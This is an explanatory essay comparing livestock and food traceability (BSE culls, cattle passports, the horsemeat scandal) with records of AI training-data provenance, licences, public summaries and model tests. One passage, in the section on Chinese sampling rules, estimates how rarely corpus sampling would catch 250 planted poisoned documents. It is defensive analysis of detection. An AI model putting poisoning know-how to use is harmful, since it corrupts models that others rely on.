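Engineers need more detail than the public summaries contain, for example to repeat an experiment or find a faulty input. Barclay and colleagues built a pilot system, dataBoM, that records this detail automatically. A researcher first describes a process as a series of "assemblies". Each one takes in data and supporting items, such as a licence or a list of the people who labelled the data, and produces an output that can go into the next assembly. Every time the process runs, the software records the actual values for that run in a "bill of lots". Barclay and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that rates traffic at Hyde Park Corner in London from a live camera. The researcher can use the bill of lots to find the photograph that produced a particular rating.

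*A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) explains why a licence often goes missing, using the example of a model trained to recognise congestion in Transport for London's images. People cropped the logos out of the images, added flipped copies to get more training data, and labelled each scene as congested or not. This produced a new image set, a set of labels and a trained model, all of which other people might reuse. The original licence may still apply to them, but it can easily become "detached". In the proposed design, each new item keeps a reference to its sources, so a user can trace a traffic rating back to the model, and the model back to the photographs.

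The example had a few sources, all with known owners and published licences. The material in a web corpus has millions of owners, so the same design would need automatic records at every stage.

Governments have taken up a related idea from software, the software bill of materials. This is a list of a program's components, which lets users check quickly whether they are running one with a newly discovered flaw. In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed on the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) lists seven groups of entries, including the models in the system and their lineage, and the provenance and sensitivity of the datasets. The guidance is voluntary, and the French agency, ANSSI, expects further changes. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*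 (2026) describes the guidance as setting out what people can reasonably expect from such a list.

A bill of materials can identify a dataset without containing it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that the bill refer to datasets by name and use cryptography to tie each reference to one exact version. A hash can do this. If an investigator later obtains the dataset, a matching hash proves that it is the version in the bill, and the developer does not have to publish the data in the meantime. This partly answers the objection about trade secrets, but it does not help the food writer, who cannot learn anything about a dataset from its hash.

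The most developed standard for describing datasets comes from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. The alliance wrote a common set of fields for a dataset's origin, history and permitted uses, then took it to OASIS, an international standards organisation. OASIS's *Call for Participation* lists Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among the companies that proposed the new committee. The committee's first draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gives 12 June as the deadline for public comment. Members have to hold further votes before a draft becomes an OASIS standard, and companies would not have to follow it even then.

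The committee aims to label data down to the level of databases, tables and columns. That suits a bank that buys customer records from a broker, because one seller and one contract cover the whole table. In a table of web pages, each row has a different owner, so a label for the whole table could give little information about ownership beyond the fact that it varies.

### Records of modified models

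*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) borrows a proposal from food law. The paper covers companies that modify other developers' models, which can make a model more capable or remove its safety features, sometimes unintentionally. An appendix on other industries describes the "one step back, one step forward" rule and suggests that regulators might require these companies to record the original model and how they changed it. After a major incident, a regulator could then find the underlying model.

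The proposal covers changes to models, not training data, so it would not help anyone find a recipe. But the food rule probably fits this part of the AI chain best. A company that fine-tunes a model knows which one it started from and can write down the name and version in a minute. Williams and colleagues also recommend that the original developers label their versions clearly, and without such labels the records would mean little.

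Suppose a modified chatbot helps someone make a weapon. A regulator could use the records to identify the base model and see what the company that modified it changed, which would help establish whether the fault lay in the original or the modification. If it lay in the original, the regulator would need to find every other product built on the same model. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has a list of customers, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download does not, so the regulator could not trace the model forward this way.

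Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers are numerous and varied. To avoid burdening all of them, they suggest that only some should have to register with an authority and show that their changes are safe, chiefly those who knowingly make significant changes to a model's safeguards or have other reasons to think they have increased the risk. This is sensible for registration but would not work for record-keeping. If three companies modify a model in turn and the second is exempt, the trail between the first and third is broken. Food law avoids this by applying its simple record-keeping rule to every business, however small, and keeping heavier requirements for riskier trades such as slaughterhouses.

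### The first link

Food businesses can follow Article 18 easily because they trade with one another. When a farmer sells a bullock, the payment paperwork names both parties. Nobody produces paperwork when a crawler copies a web page. The writer has not sold anything and may not know that the crawler visited.

The crawler's operator can trace text one step back, but only to a web address, whereas food law requires businesses to identify the person who supplied the goods. The address is sometimes enough to identify who supplied the text, as it would be for the food writer. But on a discussion forum, thousands of people may have written the text on a single domain, many under invented names.

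Fishing has a similar problem, because nobody sells a wild fish to the boat that catches it. EU fisheries rules start the record with the boat, the date and the area of sea. The record of a web crawl can likewise start with the crawler's name, the time and the web address, which Common Crawl already publishes. An operator could also save each website's instructions to crawlers at the time, which would show whether the owner had objected.

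A record like this would help an investigator trace a planted document, but it is less useful for copyright. No one owns a fish before the boat catches it, but somebody usually owns a web page, and the owner wants to know who gave permission to use it. A licensed archive comes with a contract that shows who gave it. Most pages on the open web have no such contract because the crawler's operator never asked for permission.

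## How accurate the records were, and how they were checked

Many of the early cattle records were incomplete. In December 1999, just over a year after the Cattle Tracing System opened, the British Cattle Movement Service had lost track of almost 90,000 animals. Farmers Weekly's *Tracing system loses 90,000 cattle* (1999) quotes the service's head of operations, David Crellin, as saying that in these cases "half the story is missing". Typically one farmer had reported a sale and nobody had reported where the animal went. Forty staff worked full time on finding these cattle, and another 60 corrected other paperwork.

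### Errors in the cattle database

The backlog grew as more cattle entered the database. In 2003 the National Audit Office found that 1.7 million movement reports had piled up by the end of 2002 because they conflicted with existing records or matched nothing in them. The Movement Service had prioritised birth records over movements. Special teams then cut the backlog to 1.2 million by September 2003, just under 3% of the 44 million movements reported up to then. Clearing each report took about ten minutes of staff time.

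Farmers also reported late. A fifth of reports missed the three-day limit, and around 5% arrived more than five weeks after the move.

The error rate varied a lot from one field to another:

| Field | What the audit office found in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Movement history | Gaps or conflicts for about one living animal in eight |
| Current location | Uncertain for 2% of cattle |
| Mother's number | Wrong in some way for around 5% |
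| Breed or sex | Wrong for around 1% |
| Date of birth | Possibly wrong for 17,000 cattle in England, in over 90% of cases by less than 15 days |
| Death | 32,600 cattle killed in the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak still listed as alive |

For BSE, the Movement Service was right to put dates of birth and mothers' numbers ahead of movements, because officials needed them more. An error of a few days in a date of birth made little difference when the age limit for beef was thirty months. Early on, around a fifth of the mothers' numbers contained errors, but many were trivial. For example, the government had added leading zeros to ear tag numbers in 1995, and some farmers added them to older cows' numbers too. Gaps in the movement records mattered more for controlling bovine tuberculosis and foot-and-mouth disease, which spread from animal to animal.

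Most mistakes were made on the application form. In 2000, 37% of cattle passport applications contained an error. By 2003 the Movement Service had reduced this to 25% for applications sent by post, but the rate was 33% for those sent by email and 1% for those made on its website. The website checked each entry as the farmer typed and refused anything incomplete or clearly wrong, whereas emailed applications were not checked until they arrived. The 1% probably slightly understates the errors, because a website can reject an ear tag number that doesn't exist but may accept a real number that belongs to another cow.

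Mismatched reports make the records look less accurate than they are. Nöremark, Håkansson and colleagues (2009), in *Spatial and temporal investigations of reported movements, births and deaths*, found that 20% of Swedish reports of cattle trades had no matching report from the other party. In 70% of these cases, the two farmers had given different dates. After cleaning the data, the researchers had to leave out only 0.2% of movements.

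### From errors per move to broken histories

An error rate of 3% sounds small, but an animal's history is complete only if every report in it is right. If each transfer goes wrong with probability *e*, and errors are independent, a history with *k* transfers is unbroken with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ. The share of broken histories is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ.

Vernon (2011), in *Demographics of cattle movements in the United Kingdom*, analysed 157 million movement records for 43.5 million cattle, or about 3.6 per animal. At that average, an error rate of 3% per record would leave at least one error in 10% of animals' histories, and a rate of 4% would do so in 14%. The audit office's figure of one in eight corresponds to a rate of about 3.6%.

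The fit is only rough, because Vernon's data run to 2010 and include dead animals, while the audit office counted living cattle in 2003. The number of moves also varied widely around the average. The most common number was one, and the highest was 149. Careless farms probably made more than their share of the errors, which would mean that fewer histories contained errors.

The same formula applies to the Danish recipe that passed through six transfers, from a website to a second company's model:

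| Error rate per transfer | Average cow (3.6 transfers) | Recipe (6 transfers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in online passport applications | 3.6% broken | 5.9% broken |
| 3% | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| 4% | 13.7% | 21.7% |
| 25%, as in postal passport applications | 64.5% | 82.2% |

If data handlers kept records about as well as British farmers did in 2003, roughly a fifth of documents would become untraceable along the way, or about two billion in a corpus of 10 billion.

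Data is harder to trace than this arithmetic implies, for two reasons. First, a document without its web address has nothing like an ear tag number, so its earlier history is usually lost. One cow in eight had a faulty history, but the tag number let officials pick up the trail again, and they were unsure of the present location of only one in fifty. Second, a farmer may forget to record one bullock, but a compiler who drops the address column from a dataset breaks the trail of every document in it.

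### Moves that nobody had to report

The formula leaves out gaps that the law allowed, such as unreported moves between linked holdings, which had about 13% of the UK's cattle in 2003. The government reasonably argued that cattle one farmer managed as a single group would share any disease, and that officials would restrict all the linked land together in an outbreak.

The government had meant the exemption to cover day-to-day movement of cattle between fields, but the Movement Service applied it much more widely. Trading standards officers in Gloucestershire told the audit office about a dealer they believed had linked ten holdings in six counties. The database placed the animals at his main holding, which was an office address with no cattle on it. No software would have flagged this as an error, because nobody was expecting a report.

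### Comparing the papers with the animal

Software can check records against each other, but someone has to inspect the cattle to find out whether the records are true. The government inspected 10% of farms every year, comparing cattle with their tags, passports and farm records. These inspections showed that around 48,000 cattle in England had made moves that farmers had recorded on the farm but never reported. In the 2002–03 inspection year, officials stopped all movement from 148 herds and restricted 826 individual animals until farmers corrected the records. They investigated 19 cases as deliberate.

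The audit office also found missing animals by comparing totals. Farmers registered far fewer male dairy calves than female ones, although cows bear roughly equal numbers of each. The office estimated from the shortfall that at least 75,000 male calves a year, a fifth of the total, went unregistered. Farmers killed them soon after birth because they were worth so little.

At the slaughterhouse, staff matched the passport to the ear tags, and inspectors then checked the animal's teeth. Adult front teeth replace a calf's milk teeth in pairs, and inspectors commonly treat an animal with more than two adult front teeth as older than thirty months. Teeth come through at slightly different ages in different animals, so this check could suggest that the recorded age was wrong but could not prove it.

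Some people tried to beat the check. An animal under thirty months old could be worth several hundred pounds more than an older one, so a fraudster might buy an old cow cheaply and give it the passport and replacement tags of a young animal that had died. Trading standards officers called this "cattle clocking" and had heard of fraudsters knocking out the extra teeth with hammers. In Somerset, slaughterhouse inspectors referred 340 cattle with identity discrepancies in the year to September 2003, and the age or true identity of 47 was in doubt. Those numbers are small compared with the two million cattle that went for human consumption in a year, but they include only the animals that inspectors noticed.

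DNA gives a stronger link between an animal and its papers. In 2011 the government began taking a tissue sample from every cow that failed a tuberculosis test, so that a laboratory could compare it with the carcass. Investigators had found evidence that some farmers were moving ear tags to keep a productive infected cow and send a poorer one to slaughter in its place. Because of the cost, such testing is practical for a small, high-risk group but much less so for every steak.

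### Horsemeat with beef papers

In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that it had found horse DNA in beef products from the supermarkets Tesco, Iceland and Lidl. The scandal soon spread across Europe. The National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013) describes a supply chain that ran from slaughterhouses in Romania through a Dutch meat trader and a subcontractor in Cyprus to a French processor and its subsidiary in Luxembourg.

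Cattle passports played no part in the horsemeat fraud, because the horses never had them and the fraud happened after slaughter, when meat is tracked by boxes and labels instead of ear tags. A company could follow the EU's "one step back, one step forward" rule perfectly while selling horsemeat as beef.

Investigators alleged that the French meat company Spanghero knew it was buying frozen horsemeat and switched the customs code on the packaging, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News. The meat ended up in 4.5 million ready meals. A lawyer for Spanghero's former boss said his client had not known. In April 2019 a Paris court found four men guilty of falsely labelling horsemeat as beef, according to DW's *Paris court hands down convictions over horsemeat scandal* (2019). Food Safety Magazine reports that Dutch prosecutors accused two companies of "facilitating" forgery because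 they did what a client asked without checking that it was correct.

The Irish authority looked for horsemeat because someone could profit by selling it as beef. Beef had become much more expensive, retail prices had not risen to match, and horsemeat had become cheaper. British authorities had last tested for horse in 2003 and found no significant problem. The substitution had probably been going on since at least April 2012.

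After the announcement, governments and companies tested on a large scale. The 2013 audit report gives the British results and the European Commission the rest:

| Who tested beef products for horse DNA | Samples | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK food businesses and retailers, to August 2013 | 24,480 | 47 | 0.19% |
| UK local authorities, 2013 | 514 | 2 | 0.39% |
| Authorities in EU countries, 2013 | 4,144 | 193 | 4.66% |
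| Food businesses in EU countries, 2013 | 7,951 | 110 | 1.38% |
| Authorities in the EU and three neighbouring countries, 2014 | 2,622 | 16 | 0.61% |

The formula for broken histories also gives the chance that random sampling will catch a fraud. If a share *p* of products contains horse and an inspector tests *n* of them at random, the chance of at least one positive is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the British businesses' rate of 0.19%, a hundred samples would find horse about one time in six, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 1,560 samples. Britain also sent the Commission results for 150 samples, all negative. At the same rate, a set of 150 would be all negative three times out of four.

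Testing works well when the inspector knows what to look for. A DNA test for pig, for example, would not have found the horse meat. In its response to a review of the horsemeat scandal, the UK government (2014) backed supply chain audits that do not rely on paperwork alone.

### Licence labels on datasets

Labels on AI training datasets are wrong far more often than records in the cattle database. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers that includes Longpre and Mahari, carried out the best-known audit in 2023. It compared the licences listed on websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub for more than 1,800 text datasets with the licences the datasets' creators had chosen. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong, often because they were more permissive than the creators' own.

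The auditors read the original papers and web pages, which reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30%. So the creators of many datasets had recorded a licence, but it was lost when someone copied the dataset to another site. Cattle records have a similar gap when a farmer doesn't send in a movement card, but licences were missing at more than ten times that rate.

Later audits looked at what the datasets were made from. In 2024 the same group examined nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80% of the source material carried a restriction on commercial use. In 2025 researchers at LG in South Korea took 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use and traced everything that had gone into them. Only 605, or 21%, could still be used commercially. LG used an AI agent for the tracing, so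 some of the verdicts are probably wrong, but errors would have to be very common to change the overall finding.

That 21% doesn't require a very high error rate at each step. If every dataset had six sources, and each source had an independent 23% chance of carrying a restriction that the final label left out, about 79% of datasets would have at least one omitted restriction and 21% would have none.

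### Grades for the EU summaries

Since the beginning of 2026, independent reviewers have assessed the public summaries that the EU requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a scoring method that two researchers at Trinity College Dublin developed with one at the non-profit Mozilla. An evaluator scores the answers to 242 questions as 1, ½ or 0, weights them by importance, and converts the averages into two grades, one for transparency (how clear and complete the summary is) and one for usefulness (whether a rights holder could act on it).

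In January 2026 the team searched for public summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller organisations, and also graded a Microsoft document that had a similar layout but was not labelled a public summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
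| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria's high grades need caution for a different reason. Bria trained only on licensed material, and the form has very few questions about such material, so a company that does this can score well without telling the public much.

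By August, the team's AI Accountability Lab had counted 39 summaries and 20 missing ones. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Crawl dates and website names were missing, and some companies hedged so much that their answers committed them to nothing. Microsoft wrote that it "may" filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, so a website owner would not know which ones to block. No summary listed any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

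Google published one summary for a whole family of models, even though the models differed significantly. Rather like the record for a linked holding, the summary may be accurate for the group, but nobody can tell from it which data went into which model.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which the lab has updated since August, lists 80 public summaries and 46 missing ones. The number of public summaries has doubled, but the missing share has risen from 34% to 37%. The count of missing summaries is preliminary, and the lab can overlook summaries that companies put in unexpected places. Of the 64 graded summaries, 11 scored B+ or better for usefulness, and Adobe is the only large company that published any of those 11. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got D+.

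These grades measure how well a company filled in the form. The reviewers had no access to the training data, so a well-written, detailed but false summary could earn an A. The lab's work corresponds to the Movement Service's checks on passport applications. AI training data still needs an equivalent of the slaughterhouse inspector, who can examine the animal itself.

The AI Office could become that inspector. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission has had the power to evaluate models since 2 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. But the office will not look for particular works, and the answers to its requests are only more documents.

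### Sampling the corpus in China

China has gone further, at least in its rules. In early 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed training-data requirements for public chatbots and similar services, and a similar national standard took effect in November 2025. Developers must keep a record for every source: the licence for an open dataset, the contract for a purchased one, and collection records for anything they crawled. They may not crawl pages whose owners have forbidden it.

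The 2024 document also tells developers to sample the data. If more than 5% of a source consists of illegal or harmful content, they may not collect from it. People must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished corpus and find at least 96% acceptable. Software must check a sample of at least 10% of the corpus, with a pass rate of 98%.

A sample of 4,000 items is plenty for common problems, even in a corpus of billions, because the size of the corpus hardly matters. If 4% of the corpus is unacceptable, the sample will contain about 160 bad items, give or take a dozen or so. If 5% is unacceptable, the sample will contain about 200 and almost certainly fail.

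How much of the corpus is checked matters a great deal for rare problems. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in a corpus of 10 billion. A random sample of 4,000 documents has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one of them. Software that checked 10% of the corpus would probably scan about 25, but would have to recognise them as poisoned.

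Much of what the Chinese rules count as harmful is political, including content that threatens the state or the socialist system, so the test mostly covers what a text contains, not where it came from. The source records cover provenance, but these are again paper records. Developers do the sampling themselves or pay someone to do it. An inspector could repeat the test on the same corpus, which nobody can do with a public summary.

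### Testing the finished model

An outsider who cannot see the training data may still be able to test the model. The most common method is a membership test, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data by measuring how well the model predicts each word of it. Models tend to predict text they have trained on a little better than new text.

To tell whether a model was trained on a text, a tester has to know what score the model would have given the text if it had never seen it. A model can easily predict a plain pancake recipe it hasn't seen, because thousands of others are like it. The tester therefore needs comparison texts that are just like the disputed ones and definitely weren't in the corpus. People often use texts published after the training ended, but those also differ in subject and vocabulary, so the test may detect the date instead. When Michael Duan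 and colleagues used closely matched texts in 2024, most of these tests did barely better than guessing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites statistical arguments that such tests can't reliably confirm or refute the use of a particular record.

Even a good test would give false alarms. If the food writer tests 500 recipes with a method that wrongly flags 1% of texts that weren't in the training data, she should expect five flags from a model that was never trained on her site.

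Word-for-word reproduction is much stronger evidence that a text was in the training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could continue passages from books. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the model had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token, since 0.986⁵⁰ is about one half. Training on similar stories would not produce probabilities that high. But the result shows only that the words were in the training data, and they could have come from a bought copy, a pirated one or thousands of fan pages. Failure to reproduce a text proves even less, because models memorise very little of what they train on. BSE tests had the same weakness, since they missed cattle in the early stages of infection.

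A writer can solve the comparison problem in advance by planting a made-up sentence. She draws one nonsense sentence at random from a list of 1,000, publishes it on her page and keeps the other 999 private. After a new model comes out, she measures how well it predicts each of the 1,000. If the model never saw her page, the planted sentence has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one it predicts best. She therefore knows the false alarm rate without assuming anything about how the model would have behaved if it hadn't seen her page.

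This works only for pages published before the crawl, and only if the company lets her see the model's probabilities. The phrase also has to change those probabilities enough to be detected. When researchers at Imperial College London put such "copyright traps" into books and trained a small model on them, they could not detect a medium-length sentence repeated 100 times. Longer traps with more repetitions gave a detection score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Filters that remove repetitive text would probably delete these traps.

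### Searching the corpus and proving the training

When a developer publishes its training corpus, anyone can check directly what is in it. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of its OLMo models and finds every long run of words that also appears in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. A match shows that the phrase was in the data, but not that the model got it from the matching document. The tool finds only exact wording, so it will miss an answer that paraphrases the food writer's method. It also works only if the developer publishes the corpus, so it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

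Cryptography might allow a company to keep its corpus secret and still prove what it trained on. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. Akgül and colleagues describe a system for fine-tuning that works in roughly this way:

1. The developer hashes every document with its source and licence, combines the hashes into one short code and publishes it.
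2. The developer fine-tunes a public model, and software produces a proof for every training step that it used documents covered by the code.
3. The software folds all these proofs into one final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes.
4. Anyone can check that final proof in under a fifth of a second.

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one is slow. The group measured 17 to 31 seconds of proving per training step, even though the system trains only a small LoRA add-on. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would need two to four days of proving on top of the training. The system does not attempt to train a large model from scratch, which would mean adjusting billions of parameters at every step, so its proofs start from a base model whose own training data nobody has verified. Training on tamper-resistant chips that certify which program ran takes less computation, but Akgül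 and colleagues note that these chips alone cannot settle a dispute about which data went in.

Even a proof that covered all of training would show only that the developer used the files it listed. If the developer listed a pirated novel with a forged licence, the proof would still be valid, and reading the novel would not expose the forgery. Someone checking the licence would have to ask the publisher. Fish inspectors have the same problem, because fish caught over the legal quota are genetically identical to legal ones. They have to check the boat's logbook against what it landed.

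## Finding and withdrawing what was affected

When vets confirm BSE in a cow, officials search the cattle records for her recent calves and for the animals that probably ate the same feed as she did when she was young. They cull the animals they find and test the carcasses. The UK government reports that after the 2024 case in Scotland, officials traced 45 cattle that had shared the cow's early life, culled 43 of them and found no infection. She had had two calves in the previous two years. One tested negative and the other had already gone for human food.

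Finding and withdrawing affected cattle was slower and much less complete in the 1990s, because most of the cattle had been born before passports were introduced. Where records were missing, the government relied on rules about age and date of birth, and destroyed millions of healthy animals.

### Calves and cohorts

In 1988, officials put off tracing the calves of sick cows because they had no evidence that cows passed on the disease. Interim results from a study provided some evidence in July 1996, as the calves of BSE cases had developed the disease more often than similar cattle from other mothers (Hansard, 1996). Ministers were then planning a cull of high-risk cattle, and in September they postponed it while scientists analysed the results. A team at Oxford had also calculated that the epidemic would nearly die out within a few years.

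The "selective cull" finally began in January 1997. It covered cattle that had eaten the same feed as a known case, which Just Food describes as animals born and reared alongside cases between July 1989 and June 1993. Officials contacted every herd in Great Britain in which a case had been born. By March 1998, according to Hansard (1998), they had slaughtered about 66,000 cattle and traced another 10,000 that were still alive. They also learned that about 156,000, two-thirds of the animals they were looking for, had already gone to slaughter. The minister, Jeff Rooker, expected progress to slow because the remaining animals were mostly single cattle that farmers had sold, and Britain still had no computerised tracing system. By October 2000, the cull total had reached 77,340.

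A separate cull covered calves born to BSE cows after 1 August 1996. It began as a voluntary scheme in August 1998, and farmers gave up more than 1,000 animals in the first four months. The cull became compulsory on 4 January 1999, and Hansard (1999) gives an official estimate of 10,000 animals at most. The Cattle Tracing System recorded each calf's mother but not which mothers had BSE, so state vets had to look that up in their own databases and compare the two. Northern Ireland kept both kinds of information in one system, and the National Audit Office found that this system could list the animals at risk within minutes of a confirmed case.

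Under EU law, the cohort of a BSE case includes cattle born in the same herd within 12 months before or after it, and cattle reared with it during its first year that may have eaten the same feed. Heim (2002), in *The Additional Safeguard Provided by Different Culling Schemes*, explains why the definition relies on birth dates. Officials want to find every animal that ate from the contaminated batch of feed, but this is generally impossible several years later. A birth date is a reasonable substitute because most cattle catch BSE as calves and the feed changes over time.

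Heim's report for the EU's scientific advisers cites French tests that found BSE in 0.11% of animals from the birth cohorts of known cases and in 0.003% of healthy cattle at slaughter. A cohort animal was therefore about 37 times as likely to test positive, but officials still had to kill about 900 of them to remove one detectable infection. Killing the rest of the herd removed no more detectable infections in France, Germany, Portugal, Spain and Ireland, where every further case found in a culled herd belonged to the birth cohort.

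Heim concludes that culling adds almost nothing to the protection of cattle if the feed ban works, because infected tissue from a surviving animal cannot reach another cow. Culling can still keep some infected animals out of human food, but Heim expected little benefit from this in Britain, which already kept all older cattle out of food.

### The Over Thirty Months Rule

Tracing outwards from known cases could not have found most infected cattle, because farmers had sent the great majority to slaughter before they showed signs. The government needed a rule that covered infected animals not linked to a known case and worked for cattle without reliable papers. At the end of March 1996 it banned the sale of beef from almost all cattle over thirty months old, an age inspectors can estimate from the teeth.

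*Report on Measures Relating to Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE)*, by an international panel (Kihm, Hueston and colleagues), explains that the 30-month limit was based partly on other species. In sheep with scrapie and in laboratory mice, the brain and spinal cord became infectious about halfway through the incubation period. BSE incubated in cattle for 60 months on average, which gave a limit of 30 months. Limited later data suggested that the brain became infectious after the midpoint in cattle, which would make the limit cautious for an average animal. An animal with a short incubation period could still be infectious before 30 months.

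Farmers received compensation for the cattle they could no longer sell, and contractors rendered and burned the carcasses. In little over a year, the scheme had taken 1.533 million animals by 30 June 1997 (Hansard, 1997), about twenty times the final total of the selective cull. In December 2004, Stackyard (2004) reported that the rule still led to the destruction of three-quarters of a million cattle a year. By then the government had spent about £3.4 billion on compensation and disposal. The rule also affected when farmers sold their animals, and Vernon found a sharp spike in cattle deaths at thirty months.

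| Measure | Which cattle | Number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Selective cull, from 1997 | Reared with a known case | 77,340 by October 2000 |
| Offspring cull, from 1998 | Born to a BSE cow after 1 August 1996 | Over 1,000 by December 1998, with 10,000 expected at most |
| Over Thirty Months Scheme, from 1996 | Over thirty months old | 1.533 million by June 1997, and several million in all |
| Older Cattle Disposal Scheme, 2006–08 | Born before 1 August 1996 | 406,000 |

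### Born before or after 1 August 1996

On 7 November 2005 the government replaced the age rule with a test. Cattle over thirty months old could go for food again if they tested negative, but only if they had been born after July 1996, when the last feed ban took full effect. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Older Cattle (Disposal) (England) Regulations 2005* (2005) cites European advice that older animals were more likely to carry the infection. Hansard (2004) records that ministers had a second reason, which was that officials had difficulty tracing and culling the cohort when a case appeared among cattle born before that date. Officials lacked the records they needed, so the rule excluded all of these cattle by date of birth.

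Applying a cut-off date requires much less detailed records than tracing does. After a national census of older cattle in 2000, the database still had no date of birth for 334,000 animals, but it showed that they were born before the cut-off of 1 August 1996, which was enough. Passports had started a month before that date, so almost every animal born after it had papers to prove it. *Restrictions on placing on the market and export*, which sets out the Welsh rules, treats a British animal as born before 1 August 1996 unless its passport shows otherwise, so doubtful cases are settled against the farmer.

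Cohort tracing also mattered more once the age rule ended. Britain had been able to leave most cohort animals alive because none could be used for food after thirty months of age, but EU law would require it to cull them once older cattle returned to the food chain. Farmers Weekly's *Final cattle slaughter will see an end to BSE crisis* reports that the government planned to slaughter the 3,000 remaining cohort cattle before then.

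Exports had restarted in August 1999 under the Date-based Export Scheme, a stricter version of the same idea. *Regulation (EC) No 999/2001* (2005) sets out its conditions. The animal had to be born after the feed ban took effect and be between six and thirty months old at slaughter. Officials had to know its mother, its farm of birth and every move it had made. They also needed proof that the mother had lived for at least six months after the birth, and she must not have developed BSE. If anything failed to match, the slaughterhouse had to reject the animal and officials confiscated its passport. Slaughterhouses that took these animals could not handle ordinary cattle.

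A parallel scheme for certified herds required a computerised tracing system to have been running for each animal's whole life. Records added later for an earlier period did not count, even if they were correct.

### One cow in Washington State

The United States had neither cattle passports nor a national database when it found its first case of BSE. On 9 December 2003 a slaughterhouse at Moses Lake, Washington, killed a dairy cow paralysed by a difficult calving ten days earlier. Government surveillance targeted cows that could not stand, so staff sent samples of her brain to a federal laboratory. On 23 December the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that she probably had the disease, and a British laboratory confirmed it on Christmas Day.

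Finding the products was fairly quick. CIDRAP's *Cow with BSE older than previously thought* reports a recall of more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of meat from all 20 cows the plant had killed that day. Most of the high-risk tissue had gone to rendering plants, and by 27 December investigators had located all the potentially infectious material. CDC, the federal public health agency, notes that none of it had left the companies' control. It went to landfill.

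Investigators took two weeks to trace the cow's own history. Starting from the slaughterhouse, they traced her to a herd of 4,000 dairy cows near Mabton, whose owners had bought her in October 2001. Her ear tag number matched one of 82 on a Canadian health certificate for cattle from an Alberta farm that had sold off its herd. Laboratories then compared DNA from her brain with DNA from her father's semen and from the blood of one of her calves. Canadian records showed that she was born on 9 April 1997, according to The Pig Site's *CFIA's Investigation into the December 2003 Washington State BSE Case* (2004).

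Finding the cattle that had come with her was harder. The final report, USDA's *A Case of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) in the United States*, says that 81 of the 82 animals crossed the border on 4 September 2001. Of these, 25 counted as higher risk: the infected cow and 24 others born within a year of her. Officials carried out 189 investigations and inspected every animal in 51 herds, more than 75,000 cattle.

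| Group | Number | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole shipment, including the infected cow | 81 | 29 |
| Higher-risk animals in that shipment, including the infected cow | 25 | 14 |
| Other heifers sold from the same Canadian herd | 17 | 7 |

The 17 other heifers had been sold separately, and nobody knew how many had entered the country. USDA thought the number found was about what it would expect from normal culling rates, so most of the missing animals had probably died. Officials could not show where any of them had gone, even though they had crossed the border less than two and a half years earlier.

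Officials killed 255 cattle on ten farms, and all tested negative. They could identify 35 of these as coming from the Canadian herd, and killed the other 220 because they might have come from it. The infected cow's newest calf had gone to a business in Sunnyside that raised calves for other farms. Identification there was incomplete, so officials could not tell which calf was hers and killed all 449.

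Kihm and colleagues reviewed the response at the agriculture secretary's request and wrote that killing the other 448 calves "cannot be justified on animal or public health grounds", though they accepted that officials had practical and economic reasons. They found that the investigation met international standards as far as North American identification allowed. Because of weaknesses in that identification, officials had to search more widely and could identify some animals only by elimination. The panel advised ending the search because it would yield less and less, and the department closed the investigation on 9 February 2004. The panel also encouraged the United States to set up a national identification system, which APHIS, the department's animal health service, listed among its planned responses.

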